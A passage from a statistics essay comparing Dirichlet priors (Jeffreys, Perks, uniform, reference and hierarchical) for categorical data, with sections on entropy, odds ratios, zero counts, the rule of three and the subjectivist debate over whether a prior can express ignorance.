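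Matching strengths roughly explains why the answer is near $1/k$. The reference prior for one category has a strength of 1, and a symmetric Dirichlet prior has the same strength when $ka = 1$. But the two priors have different means. For an empty category in the example, the posterior mean is 0.125 under the reference prior and 0.00025 under Perks's prior. The prior that is closest on average can therefore still give a mean that differs by a factor of 500, and Berger and colleagues report that the divergence is larger with a thousand categories than with ten.

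Particle physicists have taken up the recommendation. Casadei, Grunwald and colleagues (2015), in *Objective Bayesian analysis of counting experiments with correlated sources of background*, use $0.8/k$ to describe how events divide among several sources. In an example with two measurements, of 9 and 12 counts, the first measurement's share has a posterior mean of 0.4312 with this prior and 0.4318 with Jeffreys's, and they call the two solutions hardly distinguishable. With two categories there is no reason to prefer 0.4 to one half, because one half reproduces the reference posterior exactly. They also test, on hypothetical data, whether a particle decays equally often into electrons, muons and taus, with 17, 19 and 12 events. The electron share is 0.354 under either prior, because the choice between them matters little when every category has a dozen observations.

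#### Learning the pseudo-count from the data

A fixed pseudo-count, large or small, commits the analyst to one view of how often observations will repeat. The hierarchical prior avoids this by treating $a$ as unknown. It starts with a symmetric Dirichlet prior for $\theta$ given $a$, averages over $\theta$ to get the probability of the counts for each $a$, and then applies Jeffreys's rule to $a$, which is now the only parameter. When categories greatly outnumber observations, the resulting prior is approximately

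$$p(a) = \frac{r}{2}\;a^{-1/2}\,(a+r)^{-3/2}, \qquad r = \frac nk$$

Under this approximation, the median of $a$ is $r/3$, so the median prior strength is $n/3$. For three observations in a thousand categories, the median strength is 1, the same as for Perks's prior, and the probability that $a$ is at least one half is about 0.003.

The prior for $a$ is proper, which is unusual for a reference prior but necessary here. As $a$ grows, $\theta$ concentrates near the uniform distribution over the categories, which gives every data set positive probability. The likelihood of $a$ therefore levels off at a positive value and cannot by itself make the posterior proper.

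We can see the benefit by comparing the original example with one in which the three observations fall into three different categories. The table gives the probability that the next observation falls into a category already seen. For the hierarchical prior, the figures are limits as the number of categories grows.

| Prior | Two observations alike, one different | All three different |
|---|---|---|
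| Uniform | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Jeffreys | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Perks | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Hierarchical | about 0.64 | about 0.25 |

Under any fixed pseudo-count, it makes almost no difference whether the observations repeat. Perks's prior gives three previously unrelated categories three quarters of all future observations, which is absurd for the numbered balls. The hierarchical prior reacts to the repeat. In the limit of many categories, Berger and colleagues show that the posterior for the prior strength depends on the data only through the number of different categories observed. In a large sample of $n$ observations that fall into $r_0$ categories, with $r_0$ much smaller than $n$, its most probable value is about

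$$\frac{r_0-1.5}{\log(1+n/r_0)}$$

With 1,000 observations in only 10 categories, the prior's strength is 1.8. If they fall into 500 different categories, a related formula gives a strength of about 400. The strength agrees with Perks's value of 1 only if the number of different categories grows like $\log n$.

One drawback is that the prior for $a$ depends on the sample size. By the same approximation, with a thousand categories, the median strength is 10 for someone who plans to make 30 observations and 1 for someone who plans to make three. This dependence makes the prior hard to interpret as anyone's opinion, as with a prior that depends on the stopping rule.

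Datta and Liseo (2015), in *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun*, agree that a prior weight of $k/2$ is too much for sparse data, and they prefer the hierarchical approach. In their calculations, the most probable and median strengths were rarely above 2. But they are not surprised that Jeffreys's prior fails to separate observed from unobserved categories when there are three observations and a thousand parameters. They write that this is "too much to ask of the prior" and that looking for a good automatic choice is "hopeless". They think some outside guidance is unavoidable, and that choosing a proper prior from the Dirichlet family already provides some. They could get weights near $1/k$ from the Poisson version of the problem only by choosing a prior for pragmatic reasons.

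This seems right to me as a point about the data, but it doesn't justify choosing one half. Three observations cannot settle whether the next one will fall in a new category. When the first three all fall in different categories, the reasonable priors in the table give probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75 that the next will be new. An analyst who has to choose a prior without knowing more can still avoid one that makes the answer nearly certain.

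The alternatives also drew criticism. Sivaganesan (2015), commenting on Berger, Bernardo and Sun's paper, noted that the fixed value $1/k$ and the hierarchical prior give different estimates when the number of categories is moderate, and asked how to choose between them. Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña (2015) called the paper more of a brainstorming than a general solution, because each method needs arbitrary inputs. Berger, Bernardo and Sun agreed in their *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015), and admitted that after many years they had given up on finding the general solution. They recommend a common reference prior if there is one, then a natural hierarchical structure, and only then the closest-on-average method or a geometric average of the separate reference priors. This order puts the hierarchical prior ahead of $1/k$ for categorical data. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on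 Priors for the Multinomial Model*, rejects $1/k$ altogether because of how it treats zero counts, and defends the uniform prior.

#### Ordered categories

Survey answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", school grades and the six donations all have a natural order. For such data Berger and colleagues do find a common reference prior, by describing the distribution through successive conditional probabilities:

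$$\xi_j = \frac{\theta_j}{\theta_j+\theta_{j+1}+\cdots+\theta_k}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,k-1$$

For donations, $\xi_1$ is the probability that a player gives nothing, $\xi_2$ is the probability of giving 2 among those who give at least 2, and so on. The Fisher information matrix is diagonal in these parameters, and the reference prior makes them independent, each with the arcsine law, which is the Beta distribution with both parameters one half. The prior therefore applies one half to each two-way choice in the sequence instead of to all the categories together.

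In the running example, one player gave nothing, three gave 4 and one gave 6. The posterior mean of $\xi_1$ is $1.5/6 = 0.25$. Four players gave at least 2 but none gave exactly 2, so the mean of $\xi_2$ is $0.5/5 = 0.1$. Continuing this way and multiplying, we get a probability of 0.47 for a gift of 4 and 0.15 for a gift of 6. The amounts 2, 8 and 10, which nobody chose, have probabilities of 0.075, 0.025 and 0.025.

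The direction of counting matters, however. Before any observations, this prior gives the six donations, from lowest to highest, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/32, so the expected donation is 1.9. If we start from the top instead, the highest amount gets 1/2 and the expected donation is 8.1. After the five observations, the probability that the next player gives nothing is 0.25 counting upwards and 0.14 counting downwards. Donations have no obvious direction, unlike survival times, where a patient has to survive the first year before the second.

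Datta and Liseo ask whether the ordered prior is still sensible for many categories. It seems not to be, because the prior expected probability halves from each category to the next. With a thousand ordered categories, the first ten have a combined prior expected probability of 0.999, leaving about 0.001 for the other 990.

### Squared error as categories increase

De Campos and Benavoli approached the choice of strength through estimation error. They compared the posterior mean with the plain observed proportions. The observed proportions are unbiased but variable, while a prior pulls the estimate towards $1/k$, which adds bias and reduces variance. With a symmetric prior of strength $s$, the posterior mean has the smaller squared error at a given $\theta$, for every category and every weighted sum of categories, if

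$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(\theta_i-1/k)^2}{\theta_i} \;\le\; \frac2s+\frac1n$$

For two categories and a large sample, the Jeffreys prior meets this condition when $\theta$ is between about 0.09 and 0.91, and the uniform prior meets it when $\theta$ is between about 0.15 and 0.85. The paper gives a wider range for the Jeffreys prior, from 0.05 to 0.95, because it uses a strength of 0.5 in the calculation. But the paper defines strength as $k/2$, which is 1 for two categories.

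The region where the prior helps shrinks quickly as the number of categories grows. De Campos and Benavoli measure this region with a smaller copy of the simplex, centred on equal probabilities, and calculate how strong the prior can be for the copy to fill half the simplex's volume. The second column gives their limits for large samples.

| Categories | Greatest allowed strength | Jeffreys | Perks | Uniform |
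|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 8 | 1 | 16 |

In large samples, Jeffreys's prior is already slightly too strong for three categories, and Perks's is too strong for four. Small samples raise the limit on total strength, sharply when there are few categories. The limit is 24 for two categories with four observations, and 4.83 for three categories with one observation. For six categories, it is only 0.45 with one observation and falls to 0.37 with ten observations. De Campos and Benavoli conclude that the total strength should fall in proportion to $1/k$, which makes each pseudo-count proportional to $1/k^2$. The estimates then nearly equal the observed proportions, but no category gets a probability of exactly zero.

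Their criterion is very demanding because it allows no loss of accuracy for any single category. Rare categories cause most of the failures. If the true probability of a gift of 10 is 0.01, the observed proportion has a very small variance, and even a slight pull towards 1/6 makes the estimate less accurate. Most analysts would accept a small loss of accuracy for rare categories in return for better estimates of the others.

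Suppose we add up the squared errors over all the categories instead. De Campos and Benavoli considered this version and set it aside, because it guarantees an improvement only in the total. Let $Q = \sum_i\theta_i^2$, the probability that two players make the same choice. In large samples, the Jeffreys prior then beats the observed proportions whenever

$$Q \le \frac{5}{k+4}$$

For six donations the limit is 1/2, and about 98% of the simplex by volume satisfies it. Under the version of squared error used in the table, the Jeffreys prior is reliably better on only about 3%, so switching between the two versions nearly reverses the assessment of the prior.

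Using volume is also in tension with the assumption behind it. Filling half the simplex is a natural target if every $\theta$ is equally probable, as de Campos and Benavoli assume. But under that assumption, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is the posterior mean from the uniform prior, which has a strength of $k$. For a thousand categories, the uniform prior has a strength of 1,000, while the volume target gives about 0.0014.

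The total-error condition is a useful test for long lists. With a thousand categories, the Jeffreys prior has the smaller total error only if $Q$ is below 0.005, so the observations must be at least as varied as draws from 200 equally common categories. Word frequencies easily fail this test, since a single word with a frequency of 7% contributes 0.0049 to $Q$, nearly the whole limit. The condition is looser in very small samples because the observed proportions are erratic. With three observations, $Q$ only has to be below about 0.25. Plain proportions could therefore easily be the worse estimate in the opening example, even though the Jeffreys posterior looks strange.

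### What the prior implies about entropy

An analyst may care more about a quantity calculated from the probabilities than about the individual probabilities. In *Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors*, Seaman, Seaman and Stamey (2012) warn that a prior that looks vague for the parameters can be highly informative about such a quantity, often without the user noticing.

Entropy, the best-studied case, measures how unpredictable the next observation is. In bits, it equals $-\sum_i\theta_i\log_2\theta_i$, which is 0 if one category has all the probability and $\log_2 k$ if all categories are equally probable. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek (2001), in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, derived the mean and variance of the entropy under symmetric Dirichlet priors, correcting earlier formulas. The table applies the corrected formulas to the donation game and to a thousand categories.

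| Prior | Six categories: mean (s.d.), bits | 1,000 categories: mean (s.d.), bits |
|---|---|---|
| Perks | 1.09 (0.51) | 1.44 (0.61) |
| Jeffreys | 1.76 (0.37) | 8.91 (0.04) |
| Uniform | 2.09 (0.25) | 9.36 (0.02) |
| Greatest possible | 2.58 | 9.97 |

The Jeffreys prior allows a fairly wide range of entropies when there are six categories, but with a thousand it nearly fixes the entropy at 8.91 bits, the entropy of about 480 equally probable categories. Nemenman and colleagues write that a fixed prior "specifies the entropy almost uniquely", and they call the consequences a disaster. The entropy varies most under Perks's prior, but even there its standard deviation is small compared with the possible range of almost 10 bits.

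It takes many observations to correct this assumption. Suppose 100 observations fall into just two of the thousand categories, 50 in each. The entropy of the sample is 1 bit, but under the Jeffreys prior the posterior mean of the entropy is still 8.2 bits, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1. Under Perks's prior, the posterior mean is 1.07 bits. The small standard deviation under the Jeffreys prior is more dangerous than the inaccurate mean, because an analyst would normally take it as a sign that the data had determined the entropy precisely.

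Nemenman and colleagues' remedy resembles the hierarchical prior, although they arrived at it separately. They average over all pseudo-counts, weighting each in proportion to how fast the expected entropy changes there. Since each pseudo-count nearly fixes the entropy, the mixture is roughly flat over the entropy's whole range. In simulations with a thousand categories, the relative error of the entropy estimate fell to about 10% with 30 observations. The error can be this small because entropy is a single number and repeats among the observations carry a good deal of information about it, even though the individual probabilities remain almost unknown.

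Later work has mostly confirmed the diagnosis. Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, extend the remedy to lists of unknown or infinite length. They use a more flexible family of priors, under which the probabilities of the rarest categories can follow a power law, as word frequencies do. A fixed member of this family also implies a narrow range of entropies, so they mix over the family's parameters. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) proves that a Dirichlet prior does not improve on the entropy of the observed proportions when the list of categories is large, whether it is used to estimate the distribution and then calculate its entropy or to estimate the entropy directly.

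### Evenness and odds ratios

In one example, Seaman and colleagues used the evenness index, which is the entropy divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. With eight categories, the uniform prior concentrates the index between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.08. They proposed a pseudo-count of 0.25 instead, which lowers the mean to 0.55. The Jeffreys prior, with a pseudo-count of one half, gives a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.12.

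Kamary and Robert (2014), in *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors*, consider the worry exaggerated. They point out that a skewed prior for the index does not prove that the posterior will be misleading, and they simulated data to check. With 50 observations, the posterior mean of the index was 0.378 for a pseudo-count of one half and 0.454 for a pseudo-count of 1. With 10,000 observations, it was 0.397 and 0.396. (They describe 1/8 as the Jeffreys value for eight categories, but that is Perks's.)

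This evidence is reassuring for moderate samples, but not for sparse ones. Fifty observations in eight categories average about six per category, while the entropy problem is worst when observations are far fewer than categories. Even at 50, the difference of 0.076 is larger than the only posterior standard deviation reported for that sample size, 0.058. The comparison also seems to mix the effect of the prior with chance variation between simulated samples. The index was 0.413 for a pseudo-count of 0.125, but 0.308 for 0.1 and 0.317 for 0.25. Changing only the prior on the same data would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

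Hidden assumptions can appear with as few as four categories. Suppose an observer records whether each player gives anything in the first round and again in the second, which makes a two-by-two table. Ding (2014), in *Three Occurrences of the Hyperbolic-Secant Distribution*, shows that the Jeffreys prior makes the overall probability of giving uniform in each round, which looks harmless. The association between the rounds is another matter. Its usual measure is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of giving in the second round between those who gave in the first and those who did not. The logarithm $w$ of this ratio has density

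$$p(w) = \frac{w}{\pi^2\left(e^{w/2}-e^{-w/2}\right)}$$

with mean 0 and variance $2\pi^2$, or about 19.7. Integrating the density gives a probability of 0.56 that the odds differ by more than a factor of 10 in one direction or the other, and 0.27 that they differ by more than a factor of 100. An epidemiologist comparing disease rates in exposed and unexposed people would rarely expect anything so extreme. The same distribution arises if the analyst treats the two rows of the table as separate samples and gives each its own arcsine prior.

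Lowering the pseudo-count helped with entropy, but it worsens the prior on the odds ratio by spreading it out further. Ding writes the Dirichlet probabilities as independent gamma variables divided by their sum. The sum cancels in the odds ratio, so the variance of the log odds ratio is four times the variance of the logarithm of one gamma variable. This variance is about 6.6 for the uniform prior and 69 for Perks's. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the odds ratio is above 10 or below 1/10 falls to 0.35.

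## Zero counts and rare outcomes

When nobody has chosen a category, its predicted probability comes entirely from the prior. After five observations in the donation game, the probability of a gift of 10 was 0.028 under Perks's prior and 0.091 under the uniform prior, a ratio of about 3. If nobody ever gives 10, both probabilities shrink as the sample grows, but the ratio between them rises towards 6. The same difficulty arises in estimating the risk from a surgeon who has never lost a patient, an airline that has never had a fatal accident, or a new drug that has not yet caused a serious reaction.

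### No events in 100 trials

Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and none has a serious reaction. If $\theta$ is the probability of a reaction, the likelihood is $(1-\theta)^{100}$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$ and falls steadily from there. The Jeffreys prior then gives the posterior

$$p(\theta\mid\text{data}) \propto \theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{99.5}$$

The Jeffreys prior density is infinite at 0 and 1. The data remove the peak at 1 but leave the one at 0, so much of the posterior probability is close to 0. The posterior probability that $\theta$ is below 0.001 is 0.35, compared with 0.10 under the uniform prior. The 95% upper limit, which $\theta$ falls below with posterior probability 0.95, is 0.019 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.029 under the uniform prior. The probability that the next patient has a reaction is 1/202 under the Jeffreys prior and 1/102 under the uniform prior.

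Haldane's prior gives no answer here because its posterior is improper when a count is zero. Replacing its zero pseudo-count with a tiny positive number makes the posterior proper, but the result depends almost entirely on the number chosen. With a pseudo-count of 0.01 the upper limit is about 0.00003, and with 0.001 it is about $3\times10^{-25}$. *Overall Objective Priors* warns against this kind of fix in general. An improper posterior is usually noticeable during computation, whereas a vague proper prior gives an answer that looks ordinary but is essentially arbitrary.

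### The rule of three

Doctors and engineers often use a rule of thumb for such cases. If an event has not happened in $n$ independent trials, $3/n$ is an approximate 95% upper confidence limit for its probability. The rule needs no prior. It comes from finding the $\theta$ at which a run of $n$ trials without the event would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n}$$

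Under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that $\theta$ exceeds $t$ is $(1-t)^{n+1}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the same limit with $n+1$ in place of $n$, so the uniform prior reproduces the rule almost exactly.

For the Jeffreys prior, note that $(1-\theta)^{n-1/2}$ is close to $e^{-n\theta}$ when $n$ is large and $\theta$ is small. The posterior is then approximately proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}e^{-n\theta}$. Now let $z = \sqrt{2n\theta}$. The change of variable cancels the factor $\theta^{-1/2}$ and leaves a density proportional to $e^{-z^2/2}$ for positive $z$, which is the right half of a standard normal curve. Since 95% of that half lies below 1.96, the limit is

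$$\theta = \frac{1.96^2}{2n} = \frac{1.92}{n}$$

The table gives the corresponding results for large $n$. It includes a pseudo-count of 1/3, a default proposed by Kerman (2011) in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*.

| Pseudo-count | Posterior median | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit | P(θ < 1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (Kerman) | 0.10/n | 0.33/n | 1.47/n | 0.90 |
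| 1/2 (Jeffreys) | 0.23/n | 0.50/n | 1.92/n | 0.84 |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.69/n | 1.00/n | 3.00/n | 0.63 |

Kerman argues that a sample with no events gives no reason to think the rate $\theta$ is above zero, so any such reason has to come from the prior. This is a little too strong, because the data show that $\theta$ is unlikely to be many times larger than $1/n$. But the prior determines what multiple of $1/n$ to expect, and a larger sample does not reduce the disagreement between priors about that multiple.

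Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, find that only two of the common non-informative priors agree with the rule of three. These are the uniform prior and Arnold Zellner's prior, which has a density proportional to $\theta^\theta(1-\theta)^{1-\theta}$. Both densities are finite and positive at zero, so with enough data the posterior near zero is close to $n e^{-n\theta}$ whatever the prior looks like elsewhere. Tuyl and colleagues count this agreement in favour of the uniform prior, but they also show that the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is the only popular frequentist method that gives the rule. An analyst who prefers another method therefore need not treat $3/n$ as the right answer.

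The Jeffreys upper limit of $1.92/n$ still raises a frequentist concern. If the true $\theta$ is just above this limit, about 15% of samples contain no events, and the limit is too low for all of them. With an upper limit of $3/n$, at most 5% of samples contain no events when $\theta$ is above the limit.

Some people have used the rule of three as a forecast, expecting at most three events in the next $n$ trials after seeing none in the first $n$. Tuyl and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the rule limits the expected number of events, and the actual number varies around it. Under the uniform prior, with $n$ large, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 events in the next $n$ trials are about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The probability of three or fewer is therefore 93.75%, just short of 95%, so they suggest a "Rule of Four" instead. The Jeffreys prior would give a rule of two, because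 under it the probability of two or fewer events is 95.0%.

### The case for a pseudo-count of one

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen had already compared the standard priors in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). Kerman reports that they criticised priors with any parameter below 1, especially one close to zero, and gave examples in which such a prior affected the posterior too much. Such a prior can dominate the posterior even when the sample is larger than the prior strength. By this measure, the Jeffreys prior is weaker than the uniform prior, but after 100 trials without an event it gives an upper limit about a third lower, because it puts so much probability close to zero.

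Kerman agrees that pseudo-counts near zero are a problem but thinks the uniform prior is also too informative. In a large sample with exactly one event, the uniform prior puts 74% of the posterior above the observed proportion, the Jeffreys prior 57%, and Haldane's prior 37%. A pseudo-count of 1/3 splits the posterior almost evenly at every count except zero and $n$, which is why Kerman calls it neutral. This test can't be applied at zero events, because no value of $\theta$ lies below zero. Kerman suggests only that the posterior probability of $\theta < 1/n$ should then be fairly high, closer to 1 than to 0.5. He presents the even split as an intuitively appealing compromise rather than an ideal.

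With more than two categories, Tuyl objects to how the $1/k$ prior handles zero counts, and he finds similar problems with the reference prior for a single category. The table illustrates the effect with a hypothetical player who watches 100 people in the donation game, none of whom gives 10 units. It shows the posterior for the probability of that gift.

| Prior | Median | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
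| Perks (1/k) | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| Jeffreys, six categories | 0.0022 | 0.019 |
| Reference prior for this gift | 0.0023 | 0.019 |
| Uniform | 0.0066 | 0.028 |

Under Perks's prior, the player thinks there is an even chance that fewer than one person in 10,000 gives 10 units. A hundred observations cannot support that belief, because if one person in 200 gave 10 units, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no such gift. The median is this low because the prior put a large share of its probability close to zero before the player had seen anything.

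In the talk abstract *On the multinomial, priors and zero counts*, Tuyl (2016) calls the rival priors too informative and appeals to Jeffreys for support. Jeffreys derived the uniform prior in 1939, starting from samples drawn from a finite population, well before he published the rule that leads to one half.

### Opposite demands on the same number

Critics who study long lists of categories want a pseudo-count below one half, and those who study zero counts want a larger one, but the two groups are asking about different quantities.

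Suppose 100 observations fall into 50 of a thousand possible categories. Berger and colleagues ask how much probability the 950 empty categories should have in total. The uniform prior gives them 0.86, the Jeffreys prior 0.79 and Perks's prior 0.009. The first two seem high if the observed categories keep recurring. But Perks's figure is hard to believe too, since half of the 100 observations were the first in their category.

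Tuyl is concerned with how small the probability of one particular empty category might be. With a thousand categories, Perks's pseudo-count is 0.001, and the 95% upper limit for an empty category is again about $3\times10^{-25}$. The posterior mean is 1/101,000, far above this limit, because almost all of the mean comes from the small chance that the category is fairly common. This prior would not help someone who needs a credible limit on one specific risk.

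In a symmetric Dirichlet prior, the pseudo-count determines both how much probability the empty categories share and how steeply the density for each one's probability rises towards zero. These two roles conflict only mildly when there are two categories. Perks's prior and the reference prior then both use a pseudo-count of one half, and the remaining dispute is whether to use one half or one.

Tuyl accepts that the uniform prior is not enough when relatively many counts are zero. For that case he proposes a method that allows some probabilities to be practically zero, and he reports that it handles Berger's extreme example very well. He returns to the problem in *A Method to Handle Zero Counts in the Multinomial Model* (Tuyl, 2019).

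A simple prior for two categories shows why such an approach can help. It assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the event is impossible and spreads the other half uniformly over $\theta$. After 100 trials without the event, the probability that it is impossible is 101/102. If it is possible, the 95% upper limit on $\theta$ is 0.029. The analyst can therefore be nearly sure that a category is absent without believing that it would be extremely rare if present. But the analyst must justify the initial probability of 1/2, which is an opinion about the world.

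### Using what is known about the risk

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude more generally that if the standard non-informative priors disagree this much, none of them is really non-informative here, and that the analyst should use whatever is known about the risk.

The main example is a contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has been given to 167 patients without any reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its reaction rate at 0.018, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Under a symmetric beta prior, the limit can be anywhere between zero and 0.018, depending on the analyst's choice of pseudo-count up to 1. Every such prior also assigns a probability of one half to a reaction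 rate above 50%, which no radiologist would believe.

Winkler and colleagues instead suppose that the analyst expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure its risk is at most five times as high. A beta distribution with parameters 0.042 and 27.96 fits these two judgments. After including the data from the 167 patients, the expected risk is 0.00022 and the 95% upper limit is 0.0011. When they vary the prior strength from 1 to 5,000 and keep the prior mean at 0.0015, the upper limit never exceeds 0.004.

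The example also shows how easily an informative prior can go wrong. The expected risk falls to about a seventh of its prior value, but the data are very weak evidence for such a fall, because 167 patients given the old agent would also have had no reactions 78% of the time. The prediction drops so far because a first parameter of 0.042 puts about two thirds of the prior probability on risks below one in a million, a belief the analyst never stated.

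Kerman examined a prior built in nearly the same way and found that a second beta distribution had the same mean and 95% point but was more than five times as strong, so the two judgments did not determine the prior. For the contrast agent, the second solution has parameters of about 0.224 and 149 and gives an expected risk of 0.0007 after the same data, three times the published figure. An analyst could avoid this ambiguity by also checking what the prior implies about very small risks.

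#### When caution backfires

Their second example came from a medical test on Casey, James Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents needed to know the probability that she had the disorder. By Bayes's theorem, this depends on how common the disorder is (about 1 in 250,000), how often the test detects it (0.999) and how often healthy babies test positive, which had not happened in the roughly 13,000 earlier tests.

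A cautious analyst might estimate the false-positive rate with the rule of three, which gives 3/13,000. The probability that Casey has the disorder is then about 0.017 (the paper prints 0.018). Using the observed rate of zero would make the disorder certain. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts and chose a beta prior with parameters 1 and 999. The posterior mean of the false-positive rate is then 1/14,000, and the probability of disorder is 0.053, about three times the figure from the rule of three. A high estimate of the false-positive rate makes a true illness look less likely, so it is not necessarily cautious. They therefore recommend reporting the whole distribution and choosing the summary needed for the decision, which here is the posterior mean.

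This is a strong argument against putting an upper limit into a later calculation, but a weaker one for needing expert knowledge. With the posterior mean, the uniform prior gives 0.049, almost the same as the experts' prior, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.094. Nearly all of the improvement over the rule of three comes from replacing the limit with the mean, although the choice between prior parameters of one half and one still changes the answer by a factor of about two.

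#### The objective Bayesian reply

Objective Bayesians, who prefer priors derived by formal rules, doubt that people can state their uncertainty accurately. In his 2025 talk, Berger cites the folklore that people asked for the likely error in their own estimates understate it by at least a factor of 3. He also describes researchers who supplied variances for measurements of Cepheid variable stars and claimed that these variances were very accurate. Berger considers them some of the most careful subjective assessments in science, but a later analysis estimated a common multiplier for the variances and found it to be about 2 in one study and about 4 in another.

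His evidence concerns the size of measurement errors, so it bears only indirectly on rare events. It is a good reason to widen an expert's prior, but not to discard a known risk of 15 in 10,000. Kerman adds that informative priors can be controversial in drug safety assessments, but he accepts that a symmetric default is no longer the best choice once the rate is roughly known. For the contrast agent, the main uncertainty is how far experience with the old agent applies to the new one. Varying the prior's strength does not test this, because every prior in that comparison assumes the same average risk.

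## Whether a prior can express ignorance

An analyst who knows the old contrast agent's risk can base a prior on it. Someone about to play a new game with strangers may have no comparable information. Whether the Jeffreys prior, or any other, can describe this person's ignorance is a philosophical question, and several defenders of the Jeffreys prior think that no prior can.

### Bets before any data

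With six possible donations, someone who uses the Jeffreys prior to express complete ignorance assigns a probability of 1/6 to the next player donating 4 units. Someone who knows that every player decides by rolling a fair die assigns the same probability. Both would regard 5 to 1 as fair odds against that donation, although only the second knows how the players choose.

The two predictions change differently as data come in. After the five donations in the running example, three of which were 4 units, the Jeffreys prediction for a 4 is 0.44, while the person who knows about the die stays at 1/6. Bernard points out a similar coincidence with two categories. The probability that the next player gives nothing is 1/2 before any data, and 1/2 again after 200 players of whom exactly 100 gave nothing. Observing another player who gives nothing raises it to 0.75 in the first case but only to 0.502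 in the second.

So it is not a good objection that 1/6 cannot stand for ignorance because it can also stand for knowledge. The ignorance would lie in how easily the number moves. A better objection is that the prior also fixes how easily it moves, and this commits its user to further bets. Take the probability that the next two players give the same amount. It is 1/6 for someone who knows about the die, 0.29 under the uniform prior, 0.375 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.58 under Perks's prior. The argument then runs:

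1. A person who is completely ignorant about the players has no reason to treat any particular odds on a match as fair.
2. Every single prior over the category probabilities implies particular fair odds on a match.
3. So no single prior describes complete ignorance.

The premise about priors is arithmetic. To reject the premise about ignorance, one would have to show that particular odds are right for a person who knows nothing, and the formal rules give different odds. Bernardo accepts the conclusion, writing that "any prior reflects some form of knowledge". The remaining question is what else a prior chosen by a rule might be useful for.

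### The subjectivist case

For subjectivists, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets they would accept. The person must be coherent, meaning that nobody can offer them a set of bets, each acceptable to them, on which they lose whatever happens. Such a set is called a Dutch book. Kadane (2006), in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, counts this as a main attraction of the view, because it explains why probabilities should obey their usual rules. The case against Jeffreys's rule is short:

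1. A prior reports what a particular person believes before seeing the data.
2. Two people can reasonably hold different beliefs about the same categories.
3. Jeffreys's rule uses only the model for the data, so it gives both people the same prior.
4. So the rule cannot tell either of them what their prior is.

Under the Jeffreys prior, an economist who has run fifty public goods games and a student who has never heard of them would both assign a probability of 0.375 to a match.

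L. J. Savage doubted that anyone could say precisely what it means to "know nothing". Kass and Wasserman explain that this did not trouble him because he was a subjectivist. Subjectivists agree that unequal probabilities express more confidence in one hypothesis than another, but they do not think this needs special justification. They treat equal probabilities as one opinion among many, so they have no pressing need for a way to express ignorance.

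Kadane's other complaints concern scientific practice. The formal rules contradict one another. Their supporters plan to publish a list of recommended priors, and he asks whether it rests on a principle or only on some authors' personal recommendations. He also thinks that the word "objective" lets analysts avoid defending their assumptions, whereas someone who admits that a model is personal has to persuade readers that it is reasonable.

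In *Does it Make Sense to be an “Objective Bayesian”?*, Fienberg (2006) argues that subjective probability has an axiomatic foundation, built by Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, and that objective Bayesian methods have nothing comparable. He compares the search for the objective prior to the search for the Holy Grail. As evidence, he cites a Dutch book that Eaton and Freedman constructed against the Jeffreys prior for a normal covariance matrix.

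That result does not carry over to the Dirichlet prior with parameters one half, because this prior is proper and a person who updates a single proper prior by Bayes's theorem is safe from Dutch books. However, a person who bets using the separate reference priors for each donation is vulnerable to them. In the running example, the six probabilities from these priors add up to 1.33, so a player who bought six tickets at those prices, each returning 1 unit if its amount came up, would spend 1.33 units and get back exactly 1.

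The subjectivist argument depends on the premise that a prior reports a belief. If so, the derivation from Fisher information gives nobody a reason to adopt one half, but one half is not necessarily a bad choice. A player who thinks the probability that two strangers match is about 0.375 can adopt the prior as a personal opinion. The subjectivist has less to offer a player with no settled view, since a match probability of 0.2 is as coherent as one of 0.6.

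### Conventions, baselines and performance

Jeffreys moved away from the idea that a prior must be uniquely correct. In 1931 he wrote that a proposition has only one probability on a given set of data, and that anyone who assigns a different one is wrong. Savage called this position "necessarist". Kass and Wasserman document that Jeffreys had dropped the passage by 1957. In 1955 he allowed that several methods might be equally good, in which case scientists could choose one by international agreement, as they had with units of measurement. He answered Savage's remark about knowing nothing with "but who needs a definition?" But he still believed in an initial state of having no opinion, and he still gave equal probabilities to a finite list of hypotheses when there was no reason to favour one.

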